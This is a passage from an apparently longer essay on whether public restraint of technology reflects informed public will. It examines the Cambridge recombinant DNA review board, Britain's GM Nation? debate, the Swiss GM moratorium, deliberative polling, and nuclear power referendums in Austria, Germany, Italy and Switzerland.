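According to press reports, the group had eight members by January 1977, with Hayes as chair. Sullivan called them laymen, and none of them did biological research. Two had served on the council and at least three worked in medicine or public health, so they were not a cross-section of the city.

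According to Cambridge Day, the board met twice a week for four months, which would be about 35 meetings. If each lasted two to three hours, the members spent about 70 to 100 hours on the question. Few voters or councillors could give one issue that much time.

The board heard scientists from both sides and cross-examined them itself. It could also ask for the laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees, and hire scientific consultants if Sullivan approved. As a result, it depended less on Harvard's choice of witnesses than the council had.

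The disagreement it had to judge is clear from a debate between Wald and Meselson in front of 500 people, which Strike also reports. Meselson said that DNA recombines constantly in nature, that a new organism would have to compete with existing ones to survive, and that in fifty years research organisms had infected nobody unconnected with a laboratory. Wald replied that scientists could now cross overnight the boundaries that evolution had maintained. He wanted the laboratory in a thinly populated area and pointed out that the Harvard building was full of ants, which he thought nobody could get rid of.

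A layperson can't check the first of these disputes directly, but can compare the consequences if either man is wrong. Extra precautions would waste some money and time if Wald was wrong, while omitting them might make people ill if Meselson was wrong. The board's recommendations fit this reasoning, because they let the research proceed and added protection where it took little money or time.

### What the board recommended

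The board delivered its report to the city's health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received the recommendations on 5 January. The members agreed that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with further safeguards. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) restates them in detail.

Several of the safeguards concerned laboratory workers, who would be infected first. Each institution had to write a safety manual, train all its laboratory staff and try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in its workers, including in their intestines. Any unusual illness also had to be reported to the city. Other safeguards required researchers to check that their host strains were pure and test whether the new organisms resisted common antibiotics. Every P3 experiment had to use a weakened host and carrier that met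 the EK2 standard, so that any bacteria that escaped would rarely survive.

The board also gave outsiders a part in enforcement. Each university's safety committee had to include a technician and at least one community representative with no ties to the institution, and a new city committee would review every proposed experiment. The ordinance set a fine of $200 a day for violations and let the health commissioner close an offending laboratory. It also required premises to be free of rodents and insects, which addressed at least one of Wald's complaints, and banned any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 and EK2.

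Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that both Meselson and Wald praised the board. Wald, who still opposed the research, said the members had been highly successful at educating themselves and had used sober judgement. His praise is better evidence of a fair hearing than Meselson's because his side lost. Meselson's one reservation was that the EK2 rule made P3 work safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes answered that the rule came from a University of Michigan study and added a precaution at little trouble to researchers.

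Vellucci had wanted a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety, which no laboratory could give. He asked for another 90 days and got 30. On 7 February 1977 his proposal for a complete ban failed, and the council then passed the ordinance 9–0. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, so the council was less united than the vote suggests.

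Another councillor, Barbara Ackermann, seems to have changed her mind. She opposed the experiments during the autumn debate, though she expected the city to permit them. In February, after steering the board's proposals through the council, she called the research worthwhile and said the city couldn't stop it anyway, because scientists would do it in their basements in the next town.

### Was this rule by experts?

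Specialists in Cambridge were divided, but most of those who wanted to use genetic engineering wanted to go ahead, and the Asilomar participants had already agreed that they could. Elected politicians stopped them. Residents with no stake in the research then spent months studying it and recommended allowing it to resume under certain conditions, and the politicians agreed.

Harvard's scientists and administrators had planned the laboratory without asking the people who lived around it, so if anyone had substituted expert judgement for the public's, it was Harvard. The halt gave residents a say in the decision that they would not otherwise have had.

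The council's compulsory delay also worked much like the one Waldron recommends for public panics. The council acted in alarm, by a single vote, and the delay gave a calmer group of residents time to look at the evidence. After reflecting, they chose less restraint than the mayor wanted and somewhat more than the NIH required, though supporters of restraint often assume that people who reflect will want more of it.

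Sceptics can answer that none of this shows what the people of Cambridge wanted. There was no referendum, and an official picked the board's members, who were neither elected nor drawn by lot. The board was a forerunner of what political scientists now call a mini-public, a small group of citizens who study and discuss an issue before giving a view. Later debates on genetically modified crops tested, on a larger scale, whether so few people can speak for a whole public.

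The board's instructions were also narrow. Sullivan asked it to consider whether P3 research might harm public health within the city. He did not ask whether the benefits were worth having, who would get them, or whether people should be moving genes between species. The Harvard Crimson's 1976 article had called for a public debate on such ethical questions and on the goals of the research. A resident who thought the work was safe but wrong had no way to get that view into the verdict. The board found the research safe enough to do in Cambridge, but that doesn't mean residents wanted it.

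Even on safety, experts kept much of their influence. The ordinance began by requiring strict conformity with the NIH guidelines, so the NIH still decided which experiments counted as dangerous. Science for the People thought this classification subjective because it depended on ideas about "higher" and "lower" organisms rather than on measured risk. The activists feared that the experiments classed as less dangerous, which the halt had not covered, were just as hazardous. The residents judged how much caution to add to the experts' scheme rather than drawing up their own.

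Leber argues that historians and participants turned Cambridge into a myth about public participation and exaggerated how revolutionary the events were. Krimsky, for example, sat on the board and later wrote one of the main histories of the controversy, and reviewers at the time accused him of bias. This is a good reason to discount some of the praise. But the council's votes, Sullivan's letter and the text of the ordinance don't depend on anyone's memory, and they are enough to show that experts did not impose this restraint.

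The case shows that an elected council paused a technology and then followed the considered judgement of a small group of residents on one part of the question. It is weaker evidence that the pause carried out the public's will.

### The fears and the rules in later decades

By the time Harvard finished its laboratory, the NIH had relaxed the guidelines, and Mark Ptashne, the scientist behind the project, could do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Leber reports that nobody used the new rooms for P3 work. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant research anywhere in the fifty years since. The worst fears of 1976 now look greatly exaggerated, and Meselson's side was closer to right about the risk.

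This evidence doesn't make the board's caution a mistake, because its members had to decide before it existed. The good outcome also doesn't prove that the local safeguards worked, since research went ahead safely in places without them. The fairest way to judge the precautions is by the burden they imposed, which seems to have been small. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that people probably found them a nuisance but they turned out to be easy to follow.

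The rules didn't drive the industry away. When the biotechnology company Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1983, Vellucci said in a speech at the opening that the research didn't worry him as long as the company paid taxes. By 2000 the city had more than 40 firms doing recombinant work, according to *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000). Today 130 companies hold permits for biological research there.

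Sam Lipson, who chairs Cambridge's safety committee, believes that clear local rules helped attract biotechnology companies. He is not a neutral judge of his own committee, and Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted the companies anyway. Still, eight other cities and two states passed similar laws, so they must not have thought Cambridge's approach was ruinous.

The council could change the ordinance by an ordinary vote, and later councils did. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) no longer contains the blanket EK2 rule or the requirement to monitor workers' intestines. Changes to the NIH guidelines take effect in the city unless the health commissioner acts on them within 60 days. Laboratories still need an annual permit, and each institution's safety committee must still include someone from the surrounding community. The 1993 code also keeps the ban on experiments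 at the highest level of containment, now called BL4.

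## Public debate and votes on genetically modified crops

By the mid-1990s, farmers were growing crops made with the techniques that Cambridge's review board had judged for laboratory use. A genetically modified (GM) crop contains a gene that scientists have added or altered, for instance so that it survives a weedkiller that kills the plants around it. In 2003 the British government held a public debate on whether farmers should grow such crops, which anyone could join but whose result was not binding. Two years later, Swiss voters banned GM crops for five years in a binding vote that recorded only the number of yes and no votes.

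### Who came to the British debate

Many British people distrusted official assurances about food after the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s, and campaigners were destroying trial plots of GM crops. An advisory commission recommended a public debate before the government decided whether to let farmers grow the crops commercially. The government paid for one, called "GM Nation?", which ran for six weeks in June and July 2003.

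Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues describe how the debate worked in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). They were its official evaluators, though the organisers could not afford to pay them. About 1,000 people came to six large meetings, and councils and voluntary groups held more than 600 smaller ones. The organisers estimated total attendance at 20,000. People could also fill in a questionnaire on paper or online, and the organisers received 36,553 responses.

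GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, an article on a campaign site, reports that 54 percent of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, while 2 percent would accept them in any circumstances. Another 18 percent would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 13 percent wanted more research first. Only 8 percent were happy to eat GM food.

But the participants had chosen themselves. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. The National Federation of Women's Institutes, which opposed GM crops, had urged its members to attend. McCarthy reported in the New Zealand Herald that the biotechnology companies' association claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the questionnaires, and that the debate's chairman,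 Malcolm Grant, rejected this.

Volunteers can produce a lopsided result even if nobody organises them. Suppose 36 in every 100 people oppose GM crops, and opponents are ten times as likely as everyone else to fill in a form. Opponents will then send in 360 forms for every 64 from other people, so 85 percent of the forms will come from opponents. Collecting more forms doesn't correct this, because the proportions stay the same.

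### The people who had not volunteered

To compare views in the open debate with those of the wider population, the organisers recruited 77 people in ten small groups. They chose a broad cross-section of the population and left out anyone already closely involved with the issue. Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings its members looked into GM crops individually and kept diaries.

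Most of these people had no fixed position at first, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Like the volunteers, they did not want farmers to start growing GM crops commercially any time soon. But they favoured a delay, whereas just over half of the volunteers wanted a permanent ban. They were also more willing to accept that the technology might bring benefits, such as cheaper medicines.

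Over the two weeks, the groups became more confident in the medical benefits of GM crops and slightly more confident that the crops could help developing countries. They also became more worried about all the commonly mentioned risks, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. The debate's steering board concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage more with the issue. If so, better information would lead the public to want more restraint. The members of the Cambridge board, by contrast, let the research resume after studying the evidence.

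The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The participants also chose much of their own reading. Coghlan quotes the steering board admitting that most of them relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, without checking their accuracy. They filled in the second questionnaire at the start of the second meeting, so their answers reflect one discussion and two weeks of largely unsupervised reading, some of which may have been wrong.

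### What the rest of the country thought

Right after the debate, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to survey a representative sample of 1,363 people. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. More than half said they had mixed feelings, and only 19 percent felt well informed. While 85 percent thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, 56 percent agreed that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

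In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (2005), Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues compared this survey with the open questionnaires. They concluded that the open responses were not fully representative and that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition. The evaluators judged in their main report, which the Open University quotes, that outright opposition was "probably lower than indicated in the GM Nation? findings".

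The open debate accurately reflected how few people were eager for GM crops, but it exaggerated how many had rejected them for good. The recruited groups were very small, but their wish for caution and delay seems closer to what the survey found.

MORI had asked the same question about support and opposition earlier in the year. The share opposed fell from 56 percent in February to 46 percent in late June and 36 percent in the survey after the debate. Support hardly changed, because people moved to "neither" or "don't know". The 77 recruits grew more worried while the country as a whole seems to have grown less opposed. The last survey was mostly about risk, and its other questions may have affected the answers, so the fall does not prove that the debate calmed anyone. Still, a change in one small group is hard to interpret without knowing how opinion was changing elsewhere.

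### A licence that nobody used

The government had also commissioned a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits. The reviewers found no verified harm from seven years of people and animals eating GM products, and no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops. According to the economic study, the crops then available were likely to bring British farmers only small benefits.

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that Britain would oppose GM beet and oilseed rape, according to Hansard (2004), the official record. Field trials had raised concerns about how farmers' management of these crops would affect farmland wildlife. Britain would accept one GM maize in principle, under conditions that included growing it as in the trials. The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, said the debate had shown that 90 percent of the public opposed growing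 GM crops, and asked why the government had held it if it was going to ignore the public. Beckett replied that nobody had intended the debate as a referendum.

Whittingdale was treating the volunteers as if they were the public. But Beckett's reply would have disappointed many participants, who had suspected that the government would ignore them. Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence on policy.

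Three weeks after the announcement, Bayer dropped its maize because the conditions made it "economically non viable", according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). The recruited groups got the delay they had wanted only because of this commercial decision.

People who make the argument from substituted judgement usually assume that experts are holding back a technology the public wants. In this case, elected ministers followed scientific advice to permit a technology that few people wanted. Anyone who thinks restricting a technology requires a public mandate has to explain why this decision didn't require one too.

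### The Swiss moratorium

In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures are enough to force a national vote on changing the constitution. Environmental, consumer and farming groups used this right to propose a five-year ban on farming GM crops and livestock. The federal government and parliament both advised people to vote no, according to CORDIS's *Switzerland votes in favour of five-year GM ban*.

Swissinfo's *Swiss back GM moratorium and Sunday shopping* reported that 55.7 percent of Swiss voters approved a moratorium on genetically modified crops in November 2005, with majorities in all 26 cantons. Swiss popular initiatives like this one rarely pass. Turnout was an ordinary 42 percent, so the yes votes came from about 23 percent of eligible voters.

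Swiss voters adopted this restraint themselves, against official advice. They were not against all genetic engineering, since in 1998 they had rejected by two to one a much wider ban that would also have covered transgenic animals and patents on plants and animals (BioWorld). It is less clear how carefully they had thought about the crops. Both camps said afterwards that the crops' negative image had persuaded people, according to Swissinfo.

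The ban was due to end in 2010. Parliament has extended it five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and the end of 2030, so a ban that voters approved for five years will have lasted 25. In 2025 the lower house approved the latest extension by 153 to 42 (Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*), and nobody in the upper house voted against it (Swissinfo).

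The reasons given for extending the ban have changed. When the government proposed the first extension in 2009, it recalled the argument made before the vote that a pause would allow time for research (Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*). In 2012 a national research programme, NRP 59, reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the GM plants it studied, but Parliament kept the ban. In 2025 the stated aim was to gain time to write a law on newer breeding methods.

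The Swiss ban lapses unless a new majority renews it, which answers much of the objection that it binds future majorities. Swiss citizens can force a vote on an ordinary law with 50,000 signatures, and nobody has done so over the ban's extensions. This is some evidence that people accept the extensions, but much weaker evidence than a vote would be.

The moratorium also covers gene-edited plants, which few voters can have had in mind in 2005. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species, and its best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. When parliament extended the ban to 2025, the lower house rejected proposals to exempt such plants (AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*). The government has since drafted a separate law to approve them according to their risk, and planned to send it to parliament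 in early 2026. Scienceindustries, an industry association, says the draft is too strict to be much use. Opponents of looser rules launched another popular initiative in September 2024, so voters may decide this question.

Switzerland's neighbours, by contrast, are loosening their rules. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that treat some gene-edited plants much like conventional ones, according to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment.

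### What an informed sample can show

The political scientist James Fishkin devised a method that tries to avoid both the self-selection of an open debate and the hasty judgements of a referendum. In *When the People Speak* (2009), he argues, like Kis, that most voters have little reason to study a policy question. Ordinary polls therefore record many opinions that people make up on the spot. In one American survey, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist.

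Fishkin's remedy starts with a random sample, which should resemble the whole public. If its members get good information, enough time and a fair hearing, their conclusions are an estimate of what everyone would think under the same conditions. This extends the idea of a considered preference from individuals to a whole population.

In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of people and invite them to meet, usually for a weekend. Participants receive briefing material that people on different sides have checked. They discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, question experts and politicians, and then answer the interview questions again. At the first deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people discussed crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent.

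To find out whether the participants were unusual, researchers can compare their first answers with those of people who took the first interview but stayed at home. To find out whether the discussion changed their minds, researchers need a separate group that answers the same questions without attending. Suppose support for a GM ban rises from 40 to 52 percent among participants, and from 40 to 45 percent in the comparison group because of a food scare in the news. The discussion then accounts for

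(52 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 7 points

and the news for the other 5.

Britain's recruited groups had no such comparison, which matters because national opinion was shifting that summer. They also lacked a large random sample, balanced briefings that everyone read, and experts to question. Their hardening attitudes therefore don't show what the British public would have thought on reflection. The Cambridge board came closer, but an official had picked its members.

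The results of even a well-run deliberative poll depend on the options and briefing material the organisers choose. If they ask only whether GM food is safe to eat, they will learn little about whether people want large seed companies to own the crops. Some invitees will also decline, and those who attend may be more confident or more interested in politics than those who decline.

### Whether everyone else should obey it

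The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that even a perfect deliberative poll should not decide policy. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that the sample resembles the public only before the discussion. The more its members learn and change their minds, the less their opinions match the public's. They may end up with the opinion the public would have reached after the same discussion, but the public does not actually hold that opinion.

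If a government enacts the sample's conclusion, millions of people have to obey a decision they did not make and may not agree with. The organisers can tell them that they would have agreed after a weekend of study, but they haven't done that study. Lafont calls this blind deference. Citizens can't vote the participants out, and no citizen can know whether she would have joined the sample's majority or its minority. This is the argument from substituted judgement again, with a random sample in place of the panel of specialists. Levidow (2022) reports a similar concern that participatory exercises in general may "subvert broader democratic political processes".

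If the British government had done what its 77 recruits wanted, a woman who had gone to three public meetings to demand a permanent ban would have lost to strangers who took up the subject two weeks earlier. Telling her that they were more typical of the country would hardly help, since she could reasonably reply that she had thought about it for longer.

Parliaments also decide things most citizens haven't studied, which is the obvious reply to Lafont. But voters can remove a parliament, and on Kis's account delegation is acceptable because voters can correct the result in this way. A mini-public meets this condition if it only advises people whom voters can remove, as the Cambridge board advised the council.

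In the survey after GM Nation, 81 percent agreed that the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, but only 45 percent wanted to be consulted personally. Many people may not want a direct role themselves, which leaves room for a small group to study the question on everyone's behalf, as long as it doesn't make the final decision.

Lafont's objection largely does not apply to the Swiss vote, because every citizen could take part and those who lost could go on arguing. Fishkin's applies more, since the crops' bad image may have influenced voters more than anything they knew about them. A deliberative poll a few weeks before the vote could have helped. If its participants had moved strongly from yes to no once informed, the government could have publicised their reasons, and voters could have accepted or rejected them. Lafont supports using mini-publics in this way, to challenge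 the majority or draw attention to arguments it has missed.

Ireland used both a citizens' assembly and a referendum to decide on abortion. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. Because the decision went to the whole electorate, the assembly did not bypass anyone.

### Safety and other reasons

Most scientific organisations consider approved GM foods safe to eat. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were riskier than conventional foods. There is less agreement about growing the crops, because the environmental effects depend on the crop and how farmers manage it. Britain refused its GM beet partly on scientific grounds, so opposing that crop did not necessarily mean rejecting the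 science.

On Harsanyi's account, someone who opposes GM food only because she thinks it will make her ill is like the man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong medicine. Some opponents do seem to be like this. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the Americans who knew the least about science were among the strongest opponents of GM food (Food Safety News' *Researchers find extremists who know the least drive public opinion on GMOs* (2019)). According to The Psychologist, 73 percent of opponents mentioned food safety or health when the researchers asked for their reasons.

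But the reason people give may not be the one that matters most to them. In another American survey, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 71 percent of opponents would prohibit GM food whatever the risks and benefits. If the opponents in the two surveys were similar, at least 44 percent of them both cited safety and would want a ban even if GM food were safe, because the 73 percent who cited safety and the 71 percent who would prohibit it regardless add up to 44 more than 100. In Britain, Mallinson (*Why Rational Argument Fails*, 2018) found that belief in the sanctity of food and emotional dislike were the main predictors of rejection, while general knowledge of the debate mattered little.

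People also distinguish between techniques in ways that suggest they care about naturalness. In a 2010 European survey, 57 percent wanted to encourage moving genes between apples, but only 31 percent wanted to encourage moving genes from other species into apples (The Conversation's *Why GM food is so hard to sell to a wary public*). Worries about safety may partly explain the lower figure. But someone can accept every finding about safety and still think that farming should stay closer to nature, or that a few companies should not control the seed supply. These preferences can be considered because toxicology studies cannot refute them.

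Brandt's test is to give people the facts vividly and see what they still want. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) did something similar when they taught American students the science of genetic modification over five weeks. The students' attitudes became more favourable, whereas the British recruits had grown more worried over two weeks of reading. The students' change is better evidence of what accurate information does, because they had a structured course. But a science course gives less attention to arguments about corporate power or organic farming, and neither group was large or typical enough to represent its country's public.

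Even a considered dislike of GM food doesn't automatically justify a ban for everyone. People who think it unnatural can avoid it if shops label it. The Swiss moratorium leaves shoppers that choice, since it restricts growing GM crops but not selling GM food or animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. It also allows field trials. Defenders of the ban therefore have to appeal to something that labels can't protect, such as neighbouring fields that pollen might reach, or Swiss farming's reputation for being free of GM crops. That reputation depends on every farm following the rule, which may be why farming groups backed the ban. A farmer who wants to plant GM seed has to wait until at least the end of 2030, or persuade parliament to change the law sooner.

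## Nuclear power votes and later regret

With nuclear power, the public's wish for restraint may be short-lived. If a country votes soon after a frightening accident, people may choose a ban even though, on reflection, they would want the electricity. Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland all decided to give up nuclear power or to stop building plants, and all but Austria have since seriously reconsidered.

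### Austria's finished plant

In 1978 Austria's new reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, was ready to start. According to *before the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, opposition had been growing for three years, and the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum because he expected to win and wanted a public mandate.

On 5 November, voters rejected starting the plant by 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent. Another page on the site, *the year 1978*, quotes the totals the interior minister read out that evening, which were fewer than 30,000 votes apart. If 15,000 people had changed sides, the plant would have opened. Turnout was 64 percent, according to the House of Austrian History, so about a third of eligible voters voted against the plant.

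Party politics may have decided the result. House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* recounts that the People's Party, the main opposition, withdrew its support for the plant in 1977. Two weeks before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, according to *Kreisky may quit over atom poll*, a newspaper report from that week. This gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they didn't object to reactors. Nobody knows how many did so, but the margin was so small that it wouldn't have taken many to change the result. Kreisky stayed in office, and six months later his party won its largest majority ever.

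The most persuasive argument for starting the plant was that Austria couldn't waste all the money it had spent, according to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE. As stated, the argument is weak because the money was gone whichever way people voted. A better version is that a finished plant could produce electricity at little further cost. Voters were therefore refusing a benefit that was nearly ready, so the vote is stronger evidence of what they wanted than a poll about unbuilt plants.

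The vote took place four months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and before the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, so alarm over those accidents can't explain the result.

Parliament banned electricity from nuclear fission on 15 December 1978, according to Nuclear Monitor's *The AAI-Page* (1998). Public opinion was still unsettled in 1980, when about 420,000 people signed a petition to open the plant, nearly three times as many as signed a rival petition against it. Kreisky and the government that followed him kept looking for a way to start the plant until Chernobyl ended the attempt. In 1999 parliament added the ban to the constitution, and no large party now campaigns to lift it.

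The bare majority of 1978 grew into a consensus that has lasted for decades. Chernobyl and the big parties' decision to stop fighting over nuclear power helped a good deal to build that consensus, so it doesn't show that the 1978 voters had better foresight than everyone else. The ban has also had few downsides that most Austrians would notice, because the country has plenty of hydropower and its utilities built a coal plant a few kilometres from the reactor, using power lines meant for it.

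### Germany's phase-out

Germany decided to phase out nuclear power in 2002, nine years before the Fukushima accident that people usually associate with the decision. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new plants and capped how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended those lives by an average of 12 years.

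In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors offline for three months. Two weeks after the tsunami, voters in Baden-Württemberg gave the Greens enough seats to lead a German state for the first time. On 30 June the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022.

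The new law mostly cancelled an extension that was less than a year old, and its final deadline was close to the one the 2002 law implied. The government clearly acted in alarm and had an electoral reason to hurry, but the main effect of the alarm was to close the oldest reactors early. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) traces the German anti-nuclear movement to the 1970s and cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent supported the phase-out. Such high support four years later suggests that the public was not just reacting to a scare.

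Opinion was very different once the closures were complete. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut its gas deliveries, the government let the last three reactors run for a few extra months, then closed them in April 2023. That month, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found 59 percent against the closures and 34 percent in favour. In March 2026, a survey by YouGov and the Sinus Institute found that 53 percent thought the closures were wrong and 40 percent thought they were right, according to *Umfrage*, a news agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung.

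These figures come from different questions, so they don't track one opinion over time. The 2015 question was about a policy with seven years still to run, while the later ones were about switching off working reactors during or after an energy crisis. Someone could support the phase-out throughout and still think the spring of 2023 was a bad time to finish it.

In the 2026 survey, 39 percent said Germany should use nuclear power in future, compared with 62 percent for solar and 60 percent for wind. So at least 14 percent of respondents called the exit wrong without wanting nuclear power back. About 70 percent had little or no worry about a serious reactor accident in Europe. Their fear may have faded since 2011, or they may never have been afraid.

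### What the closures cost

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the damage done by the closures that followed Fukushima. They had to compare what happened with what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors running, which nobody could observe.

The researchers used hourly records of German power stations from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model. It predicts each station's hourly output from conditions including demand, coal and gas prices, the supply of renewable power, and the limits of the transmission network. They then used the model to predict every station's output twice, once with the reactors closed and once with them still running. If a coal plant produces 500 megawatts in a given hour with the reactors closed and 300 with them running, the closures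 account for 200 megawatts of coal power in that hour and the pollution it causes.

Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels killed more people. A 2019 draft estimated about 1,100 additional deaths and a cost of $12 billion a year. The published cost is lower, so the draft's death estimate may also be too high. The cost also depends on how much money researchers assign to each death, which is partly a value judgment.

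The total leaves out the benefits to Germans of a lower accident risk and less radioactive waste. Deschenes says these benefits are hard to quantify. But Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

Suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €300 billion, which is more than Japan's government expects Fukushima to cost. To be worth €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident every

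300 / 3 = 100 years

Ten reactors closed between 2011 and 2017, so each would need a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on this scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a tenth of the necessary risk. With the higher estimate of €8 billion, the necessary risk would be about 27 times the historical rate.

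Two accidents are too few to establish a reliable rate, and old reactors may be more dangerous than average. A voter may also care more about one disaster that empties a region than about the same number of deaths scattered over a continent. The voter could still hold that preference after learning everything in the study, and an economist can't call it a mistake. But the gap is so wide that the closures are hard to defend on expected deaths and costs alone.

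The harm also came partly from the order of the closures. Germany could have phased out nuclear power with far less pollution if it had shut its coal plants before its reactors. The data end in 2019, so the estimate doesn't cover the gas crisis or the closure of the last six reactors.

Deschenes suggests that the phase-out may have stayed popular because people lacked information about its costs and benefits. Fukushima was widely seen on television, whereas it is not possible to identify which people a coal plant has killed. If he is right, the 81 percent support in 2015 was not an informed preference in Harsanyi's sense. The study doesn't test this explanation, but a deliberative poll could.

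### Two Italian votes soon after accidents

Italy best supports the view that fear decided the votes, because it voted 18 months after Chernobyl and again three months after Fukushima. In November 1987, about 80 percent of voters chose to abolish the government's power to site a reactor over local objections. The other nuclear questions that day were about payments to local authorities and Italian involvement in plants abroad. None of the questions was about closing Italy's own plants, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power and had closed them all by 1990.

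In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back to Italy, but about 94 percent of voters rejected its plan in a referendum in June 2011. That figure overstates opposition because an Italian referendum to repeal a law counts only if more than half the electorate takes part, so people who want to keep the law often stay at home. Even so, turnout was about 55 percent, so roughly 52 percent of all eligible Italians voted to stop the plan. In Austria the equivalent share was about a third.

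On 23 September 2026 Italy's Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports a June poll in which about 55 percent of Italians supported next-generation plants. The law does not authorise any plant or choose a site, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains. It gives the government 12 months to write the rules for licensing, waste and dismantling.

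The poll was about new kinds of nuclear plant, and the government is promoting small modular reactors, so the results don't show that Italians regret their votes. Someone who voted against nuclear power in 1987 because she distrusted the reactors of the time can support a safer design now without thinking she was wrong.

Parliament has also acted against two referendum results without asking voters again. Opponents of nuclear power could therefore use the argument from substituted judgement against going ahead with it. Supporters can reply that Italians elected this parliament more recently than they voted on reactors, and that most people polled now seem to agree with it. Italians can force a repeal vote on most laws with 500,000 signatures, so opponents may get another referendum.

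### Switzerland keeps being asked

Swiss voters have decided on nuclear power many times, which gives the nearest thing to a record of one public's choices.

| Date | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | Halt new plants for ten years | 55% |
| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47% |
| May 2003 | Extend the halt | 42% |
| May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 34% |
| November 2016 | Close existing plants after 45 years | 46% |
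| May 2017 | Ban new plants and promote renewables | 58% |

Support for restraint was fairly high four years after Chernobyl, much lower in 2003, and higher again after Fukushima. This pattern fits the idea that fear rises after an accident and then fades. But the 2017 vote came six years after Fukushima and covered a whole energy law, so some people may have voted for the subsidies and tolerated the ban.

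The votes are also more consistent than they first appear. Swiss voters twice agreed to stop new construction and refused all three times they were asked to close existing plants early. A panicked electorate would have been unlikely to ban new reactors but leave the old ones running. A middle option won a majority where the drastic one failed, as in the hypothetical electorate that had to choose between stopping, slowing and full speed.

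In June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban on new plants. Opponents said in October that they had enough signatures to force a referendum, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The referendum is set for 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. In a spring 2026 poll paid for by the electricity industry's association, 50 percent wanted to lift the ban and 44 percent to keep it, according to SRF's *Umfrage zeigt steigende Zustimmung zu neuen AKW*.

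The case for lifting the ban rests largely on changes since 2017. Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* mentions the war in Ukraine, dependence on imported power in winter, and the electricity the country will need for heating and cars if it is to become climate neutral by 2050.

### When a changed majority is regret

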